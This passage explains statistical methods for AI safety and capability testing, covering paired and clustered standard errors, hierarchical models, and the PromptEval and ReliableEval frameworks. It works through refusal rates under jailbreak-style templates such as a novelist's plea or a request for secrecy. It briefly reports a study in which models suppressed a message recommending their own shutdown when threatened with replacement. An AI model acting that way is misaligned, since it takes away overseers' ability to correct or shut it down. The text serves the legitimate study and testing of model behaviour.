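Clustering by prompt usually widens the interval for a single rate, but it can narrow the interval for the difference between two models that answered the same prompts. Suppose a second model complies with prompts A to D in 0, 1, 2 and 5 of five tries. Its rate is 0.40, ten percentage points above the first model's. The clustered standard errors are 0.24 for the first model and 0.22 for the second. Combining them as if the models had answered separate sets of prompts gives a standard error of 0.32 for the difference.

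But both models refuse prompt A and comply with prompt D, so those prompts don't explain the difference. The tester should subtract the rates prompt by prompt, which gives 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and compute the standard error from these four differences. The result is 0.058, which is less than a fifth of 0.32 and also below the 0.15 that the naive formula gives for two sets of 20 independent responses.

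The variance of the difference between two models' scores is the sum of the scores' variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing helps whenever the models tend to score high or low on the same prompts. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

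Without scores for each question, outsiders have to use weaker tests. Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores for nine models on the knowledge test MMLU, but only the averages were available, so the comparison was unpaired. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Pairing also works for comparing two versions of a test. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) sends the same 100 prompts in English and Somali, and resamples each prompt together with its translation to get a confidence interval for the gap in refusals.

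Taking the difference between two models' results on the same prompt cancels any effect the prompt has equally on both, but not effects that differ between them. If a role-play template raises one model's compliance rate more than the other's, the gap between the models will vary with the template. When prompts come in families, the tester should therefore compute the difference for each prompt and then cluster the differences by family. Miller gives a formula for this.

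Comparing more than two models makes it more likely that at least one difference will be a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four models of equal ability, and testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. On real answers from six small models to 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after. Pairing at the wrong level can also inflate the standard error. On the same data, a mixed-effects model that included the subject of each question but not the question itself gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between AI models, compared with 1.30 when it included both.

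### The citation study

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) required both kinds of analysis. It measured how often AI models with web search recommend a particular person when a user asks for a real estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker, and tested whether the sources the models cite predict these recommendations. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 20 responses per prompt and 2,400 in total. They named someone in 25.8% of the responses.

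With 20 responses per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.258 within prompts, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.90, which reduces the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. The interval printed for the overall rate, 24.1% to 27.6%, treats all 2,400 responses as independent, although according to the abstract all inference corrects for clustering. With an effective sample size of 407, the interval would be about 22% to 30%. Żatuchin did resample whole prompts for the citations, and found that resampling individual responses would have made those intervals about a third too narrow.

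Accounting for clustering also changed the result for language. Nine of the English prompts had exact translations into a local language. The models named someone in 36.7% of responses to the English versions and 15.6% of responses to the translations. A test that treats the 360 responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.000007. Correcting for clustering raises it to 0.074, so nine pairs of prompts are too few to determine whether language affects how often the models name someone.

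Żatuchin warns against applying the same correction to comparisons between models. Each prompt is in only one language, so differences between prompts add noise to the language comparison. But all four models answered every prompt, so those differences cancel when models are compared, and dividing the sample size by 5.90 would correct in the wrong direction. To test the models, Żatuchin shuffled the outcomes among the 20 responses to each prompt and counted how often the shuffled data showed gaps between models as large as the real ones. This almost never happened in 20,000 shuffles. The models' naming rates ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0% for Grok 4.5.

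A tester who reports one design effect for a whole study should therefore say which comparisons it applies to.

### Single prompts and prompts never sampled

A clustered standard error measures uncertainty in the average rate over prompts, not in the rate for any one prompt. Prompts A and B produced no compliant responses in five tries each, but a prompt with a 45% compliance probability would also produce none in five tries about one time in 20. The cluster bootstrap doesn't show this uncertainty because it leaves each prompt's observed rate unchanged. To learn which prompts are dangerous, the tester needs more samples for each prompt, or a statistical model that uses data from the other prompts to improve each estimate.

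The method also can't account for variance from prompts outside the sample. Suppose the model always complies with one prompt in 100 and always refuses the rest. A random sample of 50 prompts has a 61% chance of including none of the prompts it complies with. If that happens, the clustered standard error is zero, and every bootstrap sample gives a compliance rate of zero. Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of 1%, it takes 299 independent prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%.

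More prompts help only if they come from the population the tester wants to describe. If she writes them all herself in polite English, her interval may be right for prompts like hers. It won't include any extra variation from slang, other languages or long role-play setups, and she can't estimate that variation from her data.

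## Modeling the population of prompts: hierarchical models

Clustered standard errors describe the uncertainty of only the average over prompts. A tester can model the distribution of the p_i to estimate the rate for one prompt, or to predict it for a prompt she hasn't tried. She assumes that these behavior probabilities follow a distribution with a few parameters, and estimates those parameters from all her prompts together. Such a model is called hierarchical because the responses depend on the prompt's probability, which depends on the population of prompts. The mixed model that NIST fitted to benchmark questions is one example.

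### The beta-binomial model

The simplest hierarchical model assumes that the p_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Given p_i, the number of compliant responses out of m follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The behavior rate and the intraclass correlation are

μ = a/(a+b) and ρ = 1/(a+b+1)

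The larger a+b is, the more alike the prompts' compliance rates are. In a Beta(1,4) population, the average rate is 20% and ρ is 1/6. About a third of prompts have a rate below 10%, and 6% have a rate above 50%. If a and b are both below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most prompts near 0% or 100%.

### Partial pooling

Suppose compliance probabilities across the population of prompts follow a Beta(a, b) distribution with a = 1 and b = 4, and the model complied with one prompt in 3 of 5 responses. To apply Bayes' rule, the tester adds the number of compliant responses to a and the number of others to b. The prompt's compliance probability now follows Beta(1+3, 4+2), or Beta(4, 6). The tester's estimate is the mean of this distribution, 0.40, although the observed rate is 0.60.

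The population distribution affects the estimate as if we had seen five extra responses, one of them compliant. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed rate and the population rate, with weight m/(m+a+b) on the observed rate. Here that weight is 5/10, so the estimate is halfway between the observed rate of 0.60 and the population rate of 0.20. If the model had complied with the prompt 60 times in 100, the weight would be 100/105 and the estimate would be 0.58.

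Pulling the estimate down makes it more accurate because low rates are much more common than high ones in this population. When the model complies with a prompt 3 times in 5, the true rate is often below 60%, and the model happened to comply more often than usual. Across all such prompts, the true rate averages exactly 40%. With five samples per prompt, the observed rates have a typical error of 16 percentage points, the same as guessing 20% for every prompt. The pooled estimates have a typical error of 11.5 points.

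Pooling also helps with prompts for which the model never complied. Taken alone, five refusals in five tries are consistent with a compliance rate of up to about 45%. If the tester knows that the prompt comes from a Beta(1,4) population, she can be 95% sure that its compliance rate is below about 28%.

Bayesian methods don't have to pool information across prompts. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own independent beta distribution. GPT-4o mini refused most of their 100 harmful prompts more than 95% of the time, but the analysis gave a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. This result applies only to those 100 prompts, and Kher and colleagues leave pooling and generalizing to other prompts to future work.

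### Learning the population from the data

In practice the tester doesn't know a and b. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, estimate them with a few lines of code. They describe the population by its mean θ and by d, which equals a+b, and start from a prior for each, meaning a distribution that represents what is plausible before seeing the data. The prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the prior for d is an exponential distribution with mean 1. The steps are:

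1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors.
2. For each pair, calculate how probable the observed counts would be under the beta-binomial model.
3. Resample the pairs in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled θ's as a 95% interval for the behavior rate.

In the earlier test, the AI model complied 0, 0, 1 and 5 times on four prompts tried five times each. The clustered standard error with a t distribution gave an interval from 0% to 100%. The hierarchical model gives roughly 10% to 74%, which is still wide but rules out the extremes. This is a credible interval, meaning that the rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the hierarchical model and its priors. The extra precision comes from assuming a beta distribution and from the priors.

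### The logistic mixed model

The beta-binomial has one source of variation between prompts. When requests and templates are crossed, the tester usually wants to separate them, and a logistic mixed model lets her do so. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which can take any value, so that effects can be added without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. Doubling the odds is the same step anywhere on this scale: it takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. For request r in template t, the model is

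log-odds(p_rt) = α + u_r + v_t

The intercept α is the log-odds for a typical request in a typical template. The request effect u_r and the template effect v_t are draws from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_r and σ_t. If some templates work only on particular requests, the tester can add a third random effect for each combination of request and template.

The fitted model shows how much requests and templates each contribute to the variation. It can also predict rates for combinations that weren't tested. If the tester has tried a request in four templates but not in the fifth, she can predict its rate in the fifth from the request's results in the other four and the fifth template's effect on other requests.

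There are two common ways to fit the model. One is to average the likelihood over all possible values of the random effects and find the α, σ_r and σ_t that maximize that average. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* describes this method for disease in households within villages. The other is to put priors on α and the standard deviations and draw thousands of parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data.

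*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a full set of priors for a model of compliance rates. The intercept has a normal prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5, which corresponds to a typical compliance rate of 95% and a plausible range of about 51% to 99.7%. The standard deviation between items has an exponential prior with mean 1. A tester who studies harmful requests would center the intercept's prior much lower.

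A very wide prior on this scale favors extreme rates. If she gives α a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, she assumes a 77% chance that the typical rate is below 5% or above 95%. She can catch this with a prior predictive check, which means simulating data from the priors before she looks at any results.

After fitting, she has to check that the program worked. It normally runs four separate chains of draws, and R-hat, a standard measure of how well they agree, should be very close to 1. She should then simulate new datasets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. If 60% of her prompts never complied and the simulated datasets rarely have more than 40% such prompts, the fitted model has the wrong shape. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, works through these comparisons for repeated yes-or-no trials, once with a beta distribution for the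 rates and once with a normal distribution for the log-odds.

### The typical rate is not the average rate

The intercept α of a logistic mixed model is the log-odds of the behavior for the median prompt, and the corresponding rate is easy to mistake for the average over the population of prompts. If α is −3 and the prompts' log-odds have a standard deviation σ of 2, the median prompt's rate is 4.7%, while the population average is 13.0%.

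The average rate is higher than the median rate because rates can't go below zero. A prompt two log-odds units below the median has a rate of 0.7%, about 4 points lower, while a prompt two units above it has a rate of 27%, about 22 points higher. To get the behavior rate, the tester has to convert each prompt's log-odds to a probability before averaging. She can draw 10,000 values from a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 2, convert each to a probability and take the mean. Dividing α by √(1 + 0.346σ²) before converting gives a quick approximation, which here is 12.5%. If the model has separate effects for requests and templates, σ² is the sum of their variances.

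Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) warn medical researchers about the same error in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*. Researchers often predict the risk for patients from a new hospital or other cluster by setting its random effect to zero. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) proves that, for models of this kind, the shortcut is harmless if the goal is only to predict which outcome is more likely. Both 4.7% and 13.0% are below half, so the prediction for a new prompt is refusal either way. But a tester who reports 4.7% as the compliance rate understates it almost threefold.

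The uncertainty about the average also differs from the uncertainty about the next prompt. Suppose she tests 100 prompts from this population with five samples each.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Rate of the typical (median) prompt | 4.7% |
| Average rate over the population | 13.0% |
| Approximate 95% interval for the average | 9% to 17% |
| Range that contains 95% of new prompts' rates | 0.1% to 72% |

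With more prompts, the interval for the average shrinks toward a single value, but the range for new prompts doesn't shrink, because it reflects real differences between prompts. (In practice the range would be slightly wider, since the tester has to estimate α and σ.) A company that wants to know how many harmful responses to expect in a million conversations needs the interval for the average. If it is worried about a user who will resend one prompt many times, it needs the range for new prompts.

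Intraclass correlations also depend on the scale, so readers can't compare them without knowing which scale each one uses. Software for mixed models often reports σ²/(σ² + 3.29), where 3.29 is the variance of the noise that a logistic model assumes on the log-odds scale. In this example that ratio is 0.55, but the ρ that belongs in the design effect is 0.31. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how often models give in to pressure from users, found a standard deviation of 1.66 between items and reports that items account for 45% of the variance on the log-odds scale. *RefusalBench* reports that prompts account for 2.2% of the outcome variance, but its standard deviation of 0.64 between prompts works out to 11% on the log-odds scale.

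### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has done the most to bring hierarchical models into AI testing. Its *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework of hierarchical Bayesian models for test results at several levels. Repeated responses are grouped by item, items by subdomain (such as a particular benchmark), and subdomains by domain (such as coding). The version for comparing AI models assumes that the log-odds for subdomains are normally distributed around their domain's value, the values for domains around their AI model's value, and the values for AI models around an overall value. This structure pulls the estimates at each level toward the level above.

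Luettgau and colleagues work through three cases. The first is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The hierarchical model gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Conventional 95% intervals for the same counts would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so pooling makes almost no difference with this much data. They write that conventional error bars are much narrower and could mislead, but the error bars they plot are single standard errors rather than 95% intervals.

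The overall score did change. A plain average over all items is about 78%, because most items are reasoning items, whereas the hierarchical estimate is around 65%, halfway between the two domains. The hierarchical estimate measures a different quantity, and a tester could get nearly the same number by averaging the two domain scores.

The second case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o was better on DS-1000 (coding) and BoolQ (reading) in both the hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests.

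The third case is the most relevant to prompts, because it models individual tasks. Four AI models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test for AI agents, about ten times, and some of the models did so at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one, according to a standard estimate of accuracy on new data. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

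Luettgau and colleagues say their approach gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods become unreliable. Partial pooling makes this plausible, since the estimate for a small group also uses data from larger ones. But none of the three cases tests the claim. GAIA comes closest, with about ten attempts per task, but it has 11,650 in total. The paper also doesn't check how often its intervals contain a known true value when data are scarce.

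One of the paper's decision rules is also risky with little data. It treats two AI models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with very few responses has a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrower one even if the true rates are far apart. Calculating an interval for the difference between the two rates is safer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a Python package that reads logs from Inspect. It includes ready-made statistical models, checks of how well they fit the data, and tools for rerunning an analysis exactly.

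*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used it to study misbehavior, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends shutting it down. The study collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated environments and varied 12 features of each environment. Strategic features, such as a threat to replace the AI, explained the behavior about as well as non-strategic ones, such as the amount of irrelevant text. The analysis gives each combination of model and environment a separate intercept, so it treats the environments as fixed. The effects are averages over those 11 environments, several of which are variants of one scenario.

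### Priors when there are few prompts

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the result depends on the priors, and with few prompts it can depend on them heavily. In the test of four prompts, the interval was roughly 10% to 74%. If the tester had been certain beforehand that all prompts have the same rate, the same data would have given an interval of 15% to 52%.

With few prompts or templates, the standard deviation between them is the hardest parameter to estimate. Even if a tester knew the exact effects of five templates, a 95% interval for the population standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value. If the observed value is 2 and the intercept is −3, the average rate could be anywhere from 8% to about 30%, and where her estimate falls in that range depends largely on the prior.

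Default priors can therefore be a problem. In its first two cases, *HiBayES* uses a prior that puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations between domains below 0.2. For a population centered on 20%, a standard deviation of 0.1 means that nearly all groups have rates between 17% and 23%. Thousands of items per domain are enough to outweigh this prior, but with ten responses per prompt it would make the prompts look far more alike than they are, given that *Talked Out of the Truth* found a standard deviation of 1.66. The prior that Bowyer and colleagues use errs in the other direction. It gives less than a 2% chance to an intraclass correlation below 0.2, so it will tend to make the intervals too wide if prompts barely differ.

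Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least an explicit assumption, which other researchers can criticize. Bowyer and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data that didn't match their priors, and found that the intervals generally performed at least as well as conventional ones.

The most useful reply is to repeat the analysis with several priors. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) used four priors to test whether a file's size affects how well coding agents follow its instructions. The data favored the hypothesis of no effect under all four, but the strength of the evidence varied about tenfold, from a factor of 5 to a factor of 53. If a tester's interval for a behavior rate moves that much between priors, she needs more prompts.

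### Prompts at 0% or 100%

A hierarchical model can also assume the wrong distribution of refusal rates across prompts. If the log-odds of refusal follow a normal distribution, no prompt has a refusal rate of exactly 0% or 100%, and the distribution of rates has a single peak when the standard deviation is small. But safety tests often include many prompts that the AI model always refuses and a few that it usually answers.

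The beta-binomial fits better because its curve can be U-shaped, which is why Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent tests. Their comparison on GAIA probably overstates its advantage, because the binomial model's prior put 95% of its weight on standard deviations between tasks below 1, which is too small to produce many tasks at 0% or 100%.

Even a U-shaped beta distribution can be wrong about individual prompts. In the earlier example, the model always refuses two thirds of prompts and complies 60% of the time on each of the rest. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance of compliance rates is Beta(0.2, 0.8).

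| Compliant responses | Beta estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 53% | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 87% | 60% |

The beta estimate is ten times too high for prompts that never complied. The population average is still right, because the beta distribution has the correct mean. This misfit therefore matters less for estimating an overall behavior rate than for ranking prompts or predicting the worst one. If the predictive checks reveal it, the tester can use a mixture that sets a share of prompts at exactly zero and uses a beta distribution for the rest.

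Pooling toward the wrong distribution can also understate the risk from dangerous prompts. If the population is modeled as Beta(1,4), a prompt that the AI model complied with five times out of five gets an estimated compliance rate of 60%, even if it is a jailbreak that always works. A tester who finds such a prompt should send it another 50 times, which costs little and means the assumed population will hardly affect the estimate.

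### Are untested prompts like the tested ones?

Partial pooling assumes that prompts are exchangeable, which means that before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect one prompt to have a higher rate than another. *Aspirin*, a worked example that pools six medical studies, explains that this assumption lets each study's estimate use data from the others, though doing so introduces some bias into each estimate. Predictions about new prompts require assuming that those prompts are exchangeable with the tested ones too.

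Tested prompts often aren't exchangeable even with one another. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts in popular benchmarks form groups with similar meanings. Its model groups prompts by meaning and gives each group a single success probability. On four sets of attacks against two small language models, this approach predicted held-out results with 4% to 73% less error than simpler methods. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

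For one set of attacks, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to 26% because large groups of near-duplicates no longer dominated the average. The new interval, 24% to 28%, was much narrower than the naive one of 22% to 40%. The new interval doesn't account for other groups that another test might contain, so it applies only to the kinds of attack tested.

A tester who knows why prompts differ can include that in the model. Prompts may be exchangeable within a language or a type of request even if they aren't exchangeable overall. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) fits a separate beta distribution for each domain, then weights the domains according to how the system will be used. This corrects for a test with too many prompts of one kind, as long as the test includes some of every kind.

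No statistical model can correct for prompts that the tester chose because of their results. When Järviniemi and colleagues first built their environments, they typically saw no misbehavior, so they changed the environments until some appeared. A hierarchical model fitted to those results would predict frequent misbehavior in new environments, but the prediction would apply only to environments tuned in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore report how much each feature changes the odds of misbehavior, and put little weight on the absolute rates.

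## Testing many templates with few responses each

A tester with 100 templates and 200 requests can make 20,000 prompts, and sending each one even once may cost too much. The prompts form a grid with a row for each template, a column for each request and space for one labeled response in each cell. If she can afford 200 responses, she can fill 1% of the cells, either all in one row or scattered over the whole grid.

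Scattering them is better if she wants to generalize over templates. With the variances used earlier (0.06 between requests, 0.02 between templates and 0.08 between repeated responses), 200 responses to 200 different requests give these standard errors:

| Templates | Requests in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.069 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.028 |

Using more templates costs no extra responses, though somebody has to write them. Most of the benefit comes from the first 50.

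A thin grid therefore estimates the average rate well but the rates of individual templates poorly. The tester needs these individual rates to know how often the model complies in a typical template, or in the one at the 95th percentile that a persistent attacker might find. With only four responses per template, sampling noise makes the templates seem to differ far more than they do.

### PromptEval

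Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, proposed a way around this called PromptEval. It estimates each template's rate partly from responses to the other templates. The steps are:

1. Choose the cells. Take the template with the fewest responses so far and pair it with a request it hasn't met yet, again choosing one with the fewest responses. Break ties at random, and repeat until the budget runs out.
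2. Send each chosen prompt once and label the response.
3. Fit a logistic model in which the log-odds of the behavior for template i and request j are θ_i − β_j. Here θ_i is the template's effect and β_j is the request's difficulty, meaning how hard it is to get the behavior with that request.
4. Keep the observed results, and fill every empty cell with the probability that the logistic model predicts.
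5. Average each row to get that template's estimated rate. The row averages together form the estimated distribution of rates, and the tester can read the median or any other quantile from it.

Step 1 keeps the grid balanced. If she picked cells purely at random, some templates would have hardly any responses.

Psychologists call the equation in step 3 the Rasch model and use it to compare students who answered different exam questions. It has the same form as the logistic mixed model for requests and templates, but the basic version estimates each effect separately, without partial pooling. If the AI model refuses both prompts tried in a template, the best-fitting effect for that template is infinite, so the tester has to penalize extreme values or use other information.

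The more elaborate versions of PromptEval also use the templates' wording. One uses a language model to convert each template's text into 25 numbers, and another counts features such as line breaks and colons. Both predict a template's effect from these numbers, so templates with similar wording get similar effects.

*Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves that the estimates still converge to the true values when the share of observed cells shrinks in proportion to log(r)/r, where r is the size of the grid. For a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that works out to about seven responses per row, times some constant. With far fewer, some rows would probably be empty.

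### A refusal grid worked by hand

Suppose the tester has three requests and three templates: a bare question, a plea from a novelist, and a message that asks the AI model to keep the exchange secret. She tries five of the nine possible prompts, collects four responses to each, and counts the refusals. PromptEval takes only one response per prompt, but using four here makes the arithmetic easy to do by hand.

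| Template | Phishing email | Locked car | Forged doctor's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | ? |
| Novelist | 2 of 4 | ? | ? |
| Secret | ? | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The odds of refusal are 3 when the model refuses three times out of four, and 1 when it refuses twice out of four. Adding effects on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds, so she can work out each template's factor from the cells she has. For the phishing email, the odds of refusal with the novelist's plea are a third of those with the bare question. For the locked car, the odds with the secret template are three times those with the bare question. Within the secret template, the odds for the doctor's note are a third of those for the car.

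We can now fill in the missing cells. The bare question with the doctor's note has odds of 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, which is a 25% chance of refusal. The novelist's plea also has odds of 1/3 with the car, and has odds of 1/9, or a 10% chance, with the note. The secret template with the phishing email has odds of 3 × 3 = 9, or a 90% chance.

| Template | Phishing email | Locked car | Forged doctor's note | Estimated rate | Average of observed cells |
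|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 75% | 50% | 25% (predicted) | 50% | 62.5% |
| Novelist | 50% | 25% (predicted) | 10% (predicted) | 28% | 50% |
| Secret | 90% (predicted) | 75% | 50% | 72% | 62.5% |

The bare question and the secret template look the same in the observed cells alone because she tried the secret template on the two requests that the AI model refuses less often. The logistic model adjusts for this.

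With so little data, a single response can change an estimate a lot. One more refusal of the novelist's phishing email would raise that template's estimated refusal rate from 28% to 50%. A real grid has hundreds of observed cells, and a computer searches for the effects that best fit all of them.

### Results on capability benchmarks

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on grids in which they already knew every cell, so they could hide most of the cells and compare the method's estimates with the full results. They ran 15 open models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, using 100 templates that differed in punctuation and spacing. They also used existing results from BIG-bench Hard and LMentry, with 136 to 259 templates per task. Each subject or task was a separate grid, from which they sampled 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells. For an average MMLU subject, 200 cells are less than 1% of the grid,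 or two per template.

They measured the average gap between the true and estimated quantiles. Even the basic version had a much smaller error than averaging each template's observed responses, and the versions that used the templates' wording generally did better. With 200 responses, the estimated medians were accurate, but estimating the extremes of the distribution accurately usually took more responses.

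The PromptEval paper's main claim is that a tester can "accurately" estimate performance quantiles across 100 MMLU templates with only as many responses as it takes to run two templates in full. For an average subject, that is about 490 responses, or five per template. The paper plots the errors but doesn't give figures for them. With only a fifth of the templates, PromptEval still beat simple averaging, but by less.

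Maia Polo and colleagues also wrote 100 versions of the judging instructions for GPT-4o mini, which scored four AI models of similar ability. The models' ranking changed in 36% of the versions. PromptEval again estimated the distribution of scores better than simple averaging, this time from about 2% of the grid.

These results all date from 2024 and concern the accuracy of models that are now far behind current ones. For most of the models, accuracy within a subject differed by about 10 points between the best and worst templates. The gap might be smaller with a different scoring method, since Hua and colleagues later found that much of the variation between templates disappears when a language model judges the answers.

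PromptEval analyzes each AI model and each subject separately, whereas the later *N²* (2025) predicts a model's distribution of scores on one subject from results for similar models and subjects. This worked even with 30% of the model–subject pairs missing. *N²* could help a tester who already has results for many other AI models, but it needs a much fuller grid of results than PromptEval does.

### When a template's effect depends on the request

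The logistic model in PromptEval is additive, so a template multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor for every request. Suppose half the tester's requests are about dangerous chemistry and half are for explicit stories, and the AI model refuses 50% of each when she asks directly. One template adds that the user is a high-school student who needs this for class. This makes the chemistry requests look innocent, but it also indicates that the user is a minor. Refusals fall to 20% for chemistry and rise to 80% for stories, so the template's true average is still 50%.

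If she happens to try this template only on chemistry requests, the additive model applies the drop to stories too and predicts 20% for them. If she tries it only on stories, the estimate is 80%. With an equal mix, the two effects cancel and the estimated average is right, but the prediction for each untested prompt is off by 30 points. If each template is tried on two random requests, both will be of the same kind about half the time, so PromptEval could report large differences between templates that have the same average rate.

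The overall average doesn't have this problem, because PromptEval gives every cell in the grid the same chance of selection. The plain average of the observed responses is therefore right on average, however templates and requests interact. An estimate for one template can still be wrong on average, because it consists almost entirely of predictions. To fix this, the tester has to try the template on more requests or fit a separate grid for each kind of request, since repeating the same prompts won't help.

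The plain average can also be badly wrong if she doesn't choose the cells at random, for example if she tries her jailbreak templates only on requests that the AI model refused when asked directly. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated tests in which results were missing in a biased way and items differed in difficulty. In the worst case, the ranking by simple averages correlated at only 0.242 with the true ranking, while rankings from an item response model (the family that includes the Rasch model) stayed at 0.993 or above. A statistical model can correct for an unbalanced grid in this way, but only to the extent that its assumptions hold. Maia Polo and colleagues likewise assume that the additive model is correct when they prove that PromptEval's estimates converge to the true quantiles.

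Their own data give some reason for doubt. For each AI model, they ranked the 100 templates separately on every MMLU subject. Agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.06 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a template that works well for one subject may not for another. (Rankings also agree poorly when templates perform almost equally well, so interactions may not be the whole explanation.) They fitted each subject separately, so this doesn't undermine their MMLU results. But a safety test often combines requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm, which is more like fitting all the subjects together.

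Some evidence also supports additivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, mainly change the model's general readiness to refuse and have less effect on how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. An additive model can describe a shift in general readiness.

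*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) uses a more flexible model, a factor model, to predict ratings of AI models. In a factor model for refusals, each template would have several scores, such as one for chemistry and one for explicit stories, and each request would have a weight for each score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also uses a more flexible model, with a separate interaction term for every pair of item and prompt variant. With only one response per pair, though, this interaction can't be distinguished from sampling noise, so the tester would have to repeat at least some of the prompts.

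### Giving every request its own random template

A tester who needs only the average rate can skip the statistical model. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) give every item in a benchmark its own randomly drawn setting, then repeat the run a few times with new draws and average the scores. This is the design with 200 templates in the first table. No two responses in a run share a template or a request, so the naive standard error is correct if the templates are independent draws from a large population.

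When a whole benchmark uses one setting, the results on its items tend to go up or down together. Li and colleagues tested this with 100 items from each benchmark. Randomizing the setting for each item reduced the correlation between items from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag, which asks how a short passage continues, and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, because by the design-effect formula, an average correlation of 0.457 would make the score of a single run vary by about 30 points, far more than their other results suggest.

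They also counted how many runs it takes to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points. Their method needed about 3, compared with about 6.5 for the older method of changing the setting between runs. Randomizing by item explains only part of this reduction, because their method also varied several features of the prompt at once, while the older method varied only one, such as the worked examples. Varying several features between runs, without randomizing by item, already gave part of the improvement.

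Random settings also make comparisons between AI models fairer. Depending on the setting, Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth among seven models on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues estimated that randomizing by item made a test less likely to put two models in the wrong order, for every feature they varied. A tester can also give both models the same template for each request and take paired differences.

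### ReliableEval

Randomizing by item doesn't show how much the rate varies from one template to another. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, estimate that variance directly, along with the mean, by running the whole benchmark many times with randomly drawn changes to the prompt. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for tasks that involve several documents, had already built its test sets by redrawing the instructions, formatting and examples at random. ReliableEval adds a rule for how many draws are enough:

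1. Choose a margin of error and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues use 1 percentage point and 10%.
2. Define the pool of changes that keep the prompt's meaning.
3. Run one reference model on a large number of draws, here 100. For each smaller number n, take many subsets of n draws and check how far their mean and variance are from those of all 100. The smallest n for which 95% of the subsets fall within the margin is the number to use.
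4. Run every AI model on that many random draws, and report the mean, the variance and a box plot.

Unlike PromptEval, this method assumes nothing about how templates and requests combine. It also costs more, because each draw requires a full run of 198 questions on GPQA-Diamond or 5,700 on MMLU. Lior and colleagues spent $420 on the reference model, Llama 3.3 70B, and $60 to $100 on each of the four others.

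On GPQA-Diamond, the five models' mean scores ranged from 29% to 47%, and the standard deviation between draws ranged from 1.7 to 7.1 points. The number of draws needed is proportional to the variance. Under a normal approximation, estimating a model's mean score to within 1 point 90% of the time takes about 8 draws for the least variable model and about 138 for the most variable. A number of draws chosen using one reference model can therefore be much too small for another, and Lior and colleagues also found that the models needed different numbers of draws. The rule can't return a number above 100, because the full set of 100 draws matches its own mean exactly.

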